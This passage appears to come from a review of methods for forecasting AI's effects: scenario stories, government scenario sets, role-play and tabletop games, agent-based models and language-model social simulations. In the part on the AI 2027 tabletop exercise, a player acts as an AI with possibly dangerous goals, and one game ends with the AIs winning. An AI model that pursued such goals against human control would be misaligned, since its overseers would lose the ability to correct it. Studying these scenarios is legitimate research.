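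One reader objected to the story's politics because it seems to assume that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence by 2028. The same reader thought the story had left out a likely outcome, a US government takeover of the AI companies.

Comparing *AI 2040* with events will not show whether the team forecasts well. If governments ignore the plan, its later chapters will not come true, but the team never predicted that they would. If governments follow it, nobody will find out whether superintelligence would have come in 2030. The team's ordinary forecasts have a similar problem, because since August 2026 they have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible. If governments slow it down, a missed date will be little evidence that the team forecasts badly.

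### A crisis in 2028

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by the investment research firm Citrini Research, was clearly influential, whether or not it proves accurate. Citrini published it on Sunday 22 February 2026 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its peak.

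The crisis comes from a feedback loop that, according to the memo, has "no natural brake". Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers cut their spending, so other companies lose sales and replace more of their own workers to protect profits.

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has even higher unemployment but a much larger economy. Their model leaves out recessions, so a collapse in spending cannot spread through the economy as it does in the memo. A useful crux is therefore whether the owners of AI would spend or invest enough to make up for displaced workers' lost spending.

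Share prices fell the day after the memo appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Linas, a newsletter writer, treated the memo as the cause in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, and reported that IBM lost nearly 13%, that the investment firm KKR lost 9%, and that 16 million people read the memo on the social network X.

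The timing does not prove that the memo caused the fall. US stock markets are closed on Sundays, so Monday's prices reflected all the news since Friday evening. Fears about AI had set off several waves of selling over the previous year. Some investors may have been ready to sell anyway, and the memo gave journalists a convenient explanation. A researcher could compare companies the memo portrays as victims, such as DoorDash and American Express, with similar companies it does not mention. If the named companies' shares fell much further and no other news explained the difference, the case that the memo caused some of the fall would be stronger.

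Proof that the memo moved the market would not show that its scenario was accurate. Investors may have sold because they believed the story, or because they expected others to believe it. In the story, shares keep rising until October 2026, so a fall in February 2026 does not match it. The memo also has US job openings dropping below 5.5 million that autumn. That claim can be checked against official statistics, but a weak job market could have many causes besides the feedback loop.

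The memo did prompt critics to state their objections. Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal based on current economic data (Fortune, 2026). Linas objected that the memo's scenario required the economy to change 10 to 12 times as fast as it ever had, and every force that might slow the crisis to fail at once.

### A shared basis for planning

Governments mostly use scenarios to test policies. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two and takes off in one. The two scenarios in each pair differ mainly in how much disruption AI causes. For example, workers adapt to new roles in "Augmented Growth", whereas in "Transformation Economy" AI displaces many of them and most of the profits go abroad.

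The office had used the same approach, based partly on general morphological analysis, for an earlier set in 2023. Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 32 combinations. After these were pruned to 13, experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative. The experts were choosing futures that would test policies well, so their selection provides little evidence about which future is most likely.

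The 2026 set has six uncertainties because the office separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. This lets an official who expects rapid adoption and few job losses say so. The office offers the set as a shared baseline across government, so ministries can compare plans even if their officials disagree about the odds.

The office did not estimate how likely each scenario was. It could not easily have added probabilities later, because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and assume that the UK government does nothing new. For the same reasons, nobody can score the set as a forecast. Schneider's objection to climate scenarios without probabilities also applies here, for example when a finance ministry has to divide money between retraining and cyber defence.

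However, the document does forecast that a few large companies will keep dominating the most advanced AI, and that AI will probably work more autonomously by 2030. If one of these shared assumptions is wrong, every department that uses the scenarios could make the same mistake.

Similar scenario sets are not necessarily independent evidence. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios and ten endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one actor dominates. While preparing them, the think tank exchanged informal feedback with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. If both publications describe automated research leading to rapid progress, one may have influenced the other.

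### What happens to readers' beliefs

Large audiences and political attention show that a scenario has reached people, but not that it persuaded them. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, but he was already well known as a former OpenAI researcher, and senators may invite someone without sharing their forecasts. Readership figures don't measure persuasion either, since people also share stories they consider absurd.

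To measure how *AI 2027* affects beliefs, a researcher could ask people for forecasts and then randomly give them either the scenario or a plain summary of the same data. Both groups would forecast again immediately and a few months later. *AI 2027* contains evidence about computing power and past progress, which ought to change some readers' minds. The summary would contain the same evidence, so any additional change among those who read the full scenario would come from the story. The researcher should also recruit both optimists and sceptics, because the average forecast can rise while the two sides move further apart.

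Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from other formats. Judging by Soares's audience at Harvard and the experiments on vivid detail, a story like *AI 2027* might raise newcomers' estimates but barely affect people who have argued about AI for years. Its authors revised their forecasts in both directions after publication, mainly because of new measurements and changes to their models.

The *AI 2027* website could easily collect some evidence of how persuasive the story is by asking visitors for a forecast before the first chapter and again after an ending. But readers who found the story unconvincing would be more likely to stop reading, so the second set of answers would make it look more persuasive than it is.

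## Simulated societies with human players and software agents

The AI 2027 team ran tabletop exercises because a story contains only the moves its writers think of. In a simulation, players or software agents choose the moves, so the result can surprise whoever set it up. Researchers have tested this most directly with short conflicts between a few people.

### Role play as a forecasting method

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how real disputes ended. For a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, groups of five, mostly students, played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each player read a role and a description of the dispute, and the group then negotiated, usually for up to an hour. The outcome counted as the group's forecast. Other students and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic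 decisions, read the same material and picked the most likely outcome from a list.

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green dropped one case that involved no interaction between opponents and added three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Random guess | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role players |
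|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales deal | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two US telephone companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers at a steel company, over new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
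| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. Imagining the other side's position does not produce the same benefit. In *Role Thinking*, students and naval postgraduates thought carefully about how each party would see the situation, but only 33% of the students' forecasts and 31% of the postgraduates' were correct. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. Interaction seems to help because each side's offer depends on the last one, so a person thinking alone has to guess the whole sequence.

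Eight conflicts are a small sample, and nobody can show that they represent conflicts in general. The researchers wrote the list of possible outcomes for most of them after the dispute was over, which a forecaster of an open dispute could not do. The game theorists apparently did not build formal models, so the study tested their judgement more than their theory. Only 21 of the 558 experts Green first approached sent in forecasts.

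Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, answered several of these objections. Role play reduced errors by about half in both the easy and the hard cases, whereas its advantage should have been largest in the hardest ones if Green had happened to pick conflicts that were unusually hard to judge. Armstrong was not neutral, however, since he had favoured role play for years and much of the first study's role-play data came from his own earlier experiments. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied to critics that it would be valuable for supporters of game theory to repeat the study.

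Role players also had more time and more people. In the steel case, ten students spent up to an hour producing one forecast, while a student judging alone took about 15 minutes. The extra time and people probably do not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Game theorists who spent longer were no more accurate, and in three of the conflicts students judging alone did worse than random guessing, so a majority vote among them would probably have been wrong.

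These results concern accuracy, but role play can be accurate without persuading anyone. When New Zealand broke up its state electricity generator in the 1990s, the new company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of competing firms. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the results. A manager told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

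Playing a role can even push people's views apart. Green cites an experiment in which people read identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgment. Those told beforehand that they would represent the complainant gave different estimates from those told they would represent the defendant. Someone who spends an afternoon playing an AI company's chief executive may likewise leave with more sympathy for the company's arguments, whether or not they are right.

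### Strategy games about AI

The disputes in Green's studies involved familiar roles, and most people have some idea how a union negotiator behaves. In games about advanced AI, people play organisations under conditions that nobody has experienced, and they often play the AI itself.

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game *Intelligence Rising* in 2018. Two teams usually represent governments and two represent technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree" that shows which advances depend on others. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. The results depend on each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, and sometimes on a dice roll.

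*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In almost every game, at least one team came to advocate AI safety, though this did not guarantee a good ending. Games tended to end better when governments cooperated, or when players paused development before AI reached human level.

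These patterns are the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game. They believe the game often changes players' minds. According to them, players tend to arrive with some confidence about how AI will develop and leave more aware of the uncertainty. But they call this an impression, and were working on a separate study with surveys and interviews. The published analysis contains no forecasts from before and after a game, so it does not show whether players who disagreed came closer to agreeing.

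The game's designers made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had expected. A player who leaves expecting rapid progress may have just absorbed this setting. The game's schedule turned out to be closer to actual progress than the designers' forecasts were, so players who adopted it probably became more accurate, but they learned it from the designers rather than from the negotiations.

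Players also found some roles hard. Most came from Europe and North America and were less comfortable playing China or Chinese companies. Even Americans had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. The game also concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while smaller companies actually produced many of the most important advances. Someone using it to forecast the leading company of 2024 could not have reached the right answer.

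The tabletop exercise behind *AI 2027* has 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI, which becomes more capable every round. He notes that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. This is a problem for any game about such systems, because people are least able to imitate the player who matters most.

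The outcome can also depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The AI player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes harmless ones, dangerous ones and mixtures. One participant played two versions. In the first, the US government was competent and worried about AI, and the humans paused development and won easily. In the second, China had the competent, worried government instead, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed the AIs' win to China's weaker bargaining position. Two games are too few to confirm that explanation, but two people who disagree about Chinese influence could use the comparison to find out whether it matters to their forecasts.

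The organisers do not appear to have published players' forecasts from before and after the exercise, though they could easily collect them. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations meant to prepare officials and business leaders for crises caused by advanced AI. With so many sessions, an organiser could randomly assign some groups to play and others only to discuss the briefing, in a trial similar to the one suggested for readers of *AI 2027*.

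Other organisers use such games mainly for planning. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* adapts the *AI 2027* exercise. Advocates, farming companies, AI laboratories and funders negotiate in four rounds over three hours. The organisers gave people roles that matched their expertise, which should make the negotiations more realistic but gives players less practice in seeing the dispute from another side. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version of *Intelligence Rising*, says role play is useful for finding unlikely, high-impact events that standard forecasting misses, but that any one game may produce no new insight.

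### Sugarscape

Human players are expensive, and a three-hour game cannot simulate the lives of thousands of people. An *agent-based model* replaces the players with software agents that follow written rules. One of the best-known examples is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*.

Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each square can hold up to four units of sugar, and two regions are much richer than the rest. Every agent has some sugar, a random range of vision and a random metabolism, which is the amount of sugar it burns each turn. The basic loop is short:

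1. The agent looks along the four directions of the grid, as far as it can see.
2. It moves to the free square with the most sugar, or to the nearest one if several are equally good.
3. It collects all the sugar there and burns what its metabolism requires.
4. It dies if it has run out of sugar or reached its maximum age, and a new random agent replaces it.
5. After all the agents have moved, each square grows back one unit of sugar, up to its limit.

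Suppose an agent holds 10 units, sees three squares and burns two units a turn. If it finds a square with four units, it ends the turn with 12. Another agent might see only one square and burn four units a turn. In a poor region where it finds one unit a turn, 10 units would last it only three turns.

Wealth is spread fairly evenly at the start, but after many turns most agents have little and a few have a great deal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents have the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything, rises from about 0.23 to about 0.50. This inequality results from differences in vision and metabolism, the uneven land, and luck in where agents start and how long they live, rather than from any rule about inequality.

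Epstein calls this kind of result *generative sufficiency*, meaning that the rules are enough to produce the pattern. The result refutes the claim that such inequality could only come from theft, inheritance or government policy, because this version of Sugarscape has none of them. But it doesn't show that the same rules produced inequality in any actual society.

A different model gives nearly the same Gini coefficient. In this model, 1,000 people start with $100 each. In each round, a randomly chosen person gives $1 to another randomly chosen person, unless the giver has nothing left. After enough rounds, the Gini coefficient settles at about 0.50, although everyone is equally able and nobody produces anything. Someone who only had data on the distribution of wealth could not tell which model was right.

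Records of how individuals' wealth changed over decades could favour one model over the other. In the giving model, everyone's fortune drifts at random, so a person who is rich now has the same long-run prospects as anyone else. In Sugarscape, an agent with good vision and a low metabolism keeps those advantages for life. Fitting World3 to fifty years of data ran into the same difficulty in telling models apart, since models that predict very different futures can match the same past.

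Agent-based models can help people in a dispute. If one person attributes inequality to ability and another to luck, each can write that explanation as rules, run them and see what else the rules imply. This is easier with Sugarscape than with most social theories because its rules fit on one page.

### Agents built on language models

Sugarscape agents cannot negotiate a contract or start a rumour unless a programmer writes a rule for it. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to generate such behaviour. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small virtual town with 25 characters, each starting with a one-paragraph description of its job, relationships and aims.

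The software keeps a written log of everything a character observes. When the character has to act, the software searches the log and scores each entry by how recent it is, how important the language model rated it and how closely it relates to the current situation. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt, and the language model writes what the character does next. From time to time, the model summarises recent entries into broader conclusions, which also go into the log. Each morning it writes a plan for the character's day, and it revises the plan when something unexpected happens.

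The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and five of the 12 who had been invited came. Nobody had written a rule for spreading invitations. But the language model's training data included many descriptions of parties, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from the characters' interaction and how much from that data.

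Believable behaviour is a weak test, and Park and colleagues tried a stricter one in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The real participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because a person's answers can vary from one time to the next.

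The agents matched about 69% of the answers given by the people they modeled, and the participants matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main result of 85%. Agents given only a person's basic demographic details scored 71% on the same measure, so the interviews added useful information. The agents were less accurate at predicting behavior in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger.

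This is good evidence about individual answers to a survey but much weaker evidence about a society, because the agents never interacted. When agents react to one another, small errors that they all share can build up instead of cancelling out. For example, if every agent is slightly too polite, a simulated strike might end much sooner than a real one would.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares teams of human experts with teams simulated by language models in a wargame about a US-China crisis. For about half of the possible actions, the difference was not statistically significant. On others, the models differed consistently from the humans. In the first move, all the simulated teams were more inclined than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, and some were also more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets automatically. A forecast that depended on one of these decisions could therefore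 be wrong even if the models resembled the humans on average.

Later simulations are far larger. *AgentSociety* (2025), from Tsinghua University, simulated more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, a basic income and a hurricane. In another 2025 study, *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg let language-model agents post, repost and follow one another on a very simple platform. Like-minded agents clustered together and a small elite attracted most of the attention, even though no algorithm was promoting divisive posts. As with Sugarscape, this shows that the pattern can arise without such an algorithm, but not how much the algorithms of real platforms contribute to it.

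### A platform for AI agents

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are meant to take part, though people can watch. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) later recorded over 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

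Researchers who studied the site reached different conclusions about whether this was a society. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of their communities and enforced those norms, much as people do. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that the activity was either largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, without sustained exchange, or a kind of social behaviour very unlike human conversation.

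Both descriptions can be accurate, because a community can have recognisable norms but few real conversations. But convergence on norms is hard to interpret when many agents run on the same few language models. Two copies of one model may write alike because they influenced each other, or because they would have written alike anyway. To separate these explanations, a researcher could show some new agents a community's posts and others unrelated posts, then compare what they write.

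Attention on Moltbook was also highly concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a much more unequal distribution than those found in human social and economic systems. Anyone using the site to model human social media would have greatly overestimated this inequality. Ting (2026) argues in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* that such comparisons are not very useful, because agents differ from humans in their motivations and ways of communicating.

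Moltbook is also an imperfect experiment on AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a platform with no humans in the interaction, but people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. The security company Wiz examined the site's exposed database and found only about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, and no way to check whether an "agent" was a person. A striking post may therefore reflect one owner's instructions.

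### Why realistic behaviour is not enough

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations of this kind and found that many studies relied on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable. Traditional agent-based models were already difficult to validate, and they think language models may make this worse, because nobody can read the rules the agents follow, the results vary from run to run, and the models carry cultural biases. The review was published in a journal in 2026 under a new title, which included the phrase "the central challenge" to describe validation.

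One of the best-documented faults of language-model agents is that they vary too little. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews in which agents drift towards an "average persona", and most studies that measured variation found less of it than in human populations. An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much variety can matter. Suppose 100 firms are deciding whether to replace their accountants with AI. One will switch at once, another will switch once one other firm has, another once two others have, and so on up to 99. The first firm triggers the second, those two trigger the third, and eventually all 100 switch.

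If 100 identical average firms replace them, and each waits until about 50 others have switched, no firm ever switches. This is the opposite of the earlier outcome, even though the firms' average caution is the same.

The same example shows how a small change in a prompt can greatly change a simulation's result. If the second firm waits for two others instead of one, the chain breaks and only the first firm switches. A simulated executive might become that much more cautious because a researcher wrote "consider the risks" instead of "consider the options", or because a company updated the language model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checking results against such changes. A basic audit would repeat a simulation with reworded prompts and several language models, and report which results hold across all of them.

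A language model asked to simulate bankers in September 2008 has been trained on accounts of what happened next. If its agents start a panic, they may be reproducing those accounts rather than responding to the simulated balance sheets. Changing the names helps only if the remaining details do not reveal the case. Green faced the same problem with people, so he disguised most of the conflicts and excluded participants who identified them.

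Defenders of the method accept most of these faults but think researchers can reduce them. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) that lack of diversity, bias and poor generalisation are tractable problems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes partial remedies, such as testing many versions of a prompt and building simulations around an explicit causal model whose hypotheses researchers can test.

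A 2024 study by Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues is the strongest reply so far to the objection about training data. They had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was no lower for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, which shows that a language model can do more than remember published results. But the participants answered questions separately, so the study does not address Larooij and Törnberg's concern about whole societies.

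### Stand-ins for digital workers

Most of these faults matter only if the agents are supposed to represent people. If a company in 2035 uses a million copies of one AI system, those copies really will be similar and will respond to small changes in their instructions. A simulation with too little variety for a human town might be about right for that company. Many of the agents on Moltbook are already used elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers.

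Microsoft researchers tested agents in this way in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an artificial market in which AI agents shop for customers and other agents sell for businesses. The best models came close to the optimal result for customers, but only when the search system worked ideally. All the models strongly favoured the first acceptable-looking offer. Answering quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. The researchers did not have to assume that the agents resembled human shoppers, because they were studying the shopping agents themselves.

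This would be evidence about the 2040s only if several conditions held. Future systems would need similar habits, although developers can train a bias away once somebody points it out. They would also need comparable memory and independence, since an agent that forgets a bad supplier after each purchase behaves differently from one that remembers it for years. Their owners would need to give them similar goals. Laws would need to stay similar too, but they might change, for instance by making owners liable for what their agents buy. Finally, agents would have to act in a test as they do when real money is at stake.

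These results are unlikely to all hold for two decades. Those that depend only on workers being copies are more likely to last than those about one model's habits. Suppose each of 1,000 human traders has an independent 5% chance of selling in a panic. About 50 will sell, and almost certainly fewer than 100. If the traders are instead identical copies that see the same news and always make the same choice, the expected number of sellers is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 sell at once. That conclusion would hold through many changes of model, as long as the copies stayed alike.

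Researchers could test whether a result is specific to current AI systems by running the same market with several generations of them. If the preference for first offers shrinks with each generation, it does not belong in a scenario for 2045. Even if today's language models predict other AI systems well, they are doubtful stand-ins for Hanson's ems, which would keep human minds. Agents built from long interviews might be closer, but they imitate what a person says rather than how that person's brain works.

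### A fair test

A simulation of a society should have to predict something that the researchers who built it do not already know. It could, for example, predict the effects of a planned change on a real platform for AI agents, such as a limit on how often they can post. Before the change, the researchers would publish their code, prompts, choice of language model and forecasts for a few measurable outcomes, such as the share of upvotes going to the top 10% of posts a month later. They could not adjust any of this afterwards.

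The researchers should compare the forecast with simpler ones, such as no change, the current trend, the median of a group of forecasters, and a basic agent-based model with a handful of rules. They should also ask the same language model for a direct prediction, without any simulation. If that prediction is just as accurate, simulating thousands of agents has used more computing without improving the forecast.

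An outcome's frequency in a simulation can differ from its real-world probability. If a price war breaks out in 90 of 100 runs, that shows only how often one occurs under a fixed set of assumptions. All 100 runs could share the same mistake about how sellers behave. Researchers would need to compare many such forecasts with real events to learn whether outcomes that appear in 90% of runs happen about 90% of the time.

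Historical cases would provide such a record sooner, but they have to postdate the language model's training or be too obscure for it to recognise. Benjamin Manning and John Horton avoided this problem in *General Social Agents* (2025) by inventing a huge collection of strategic games that nobody had played. They built their agents using human data from a few related games, registered their plan in advance and drew 1,500 of the new games at random. On average, the agents predicted people's first moves better than both standard game theory and the same language model without that preparation.

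This is the kind of evidence that Larooij and Törnberg found missing from most of the field, though a first move in a short game is far simpler than a labour market. The next step would be a test in which the agents interact for weeks and the outcome depends on how they respond to one another. Before the test, two people who disagree about digital economies could state how each possible result would change their forecasts, so that the test would measure convergence as well as accuracy.
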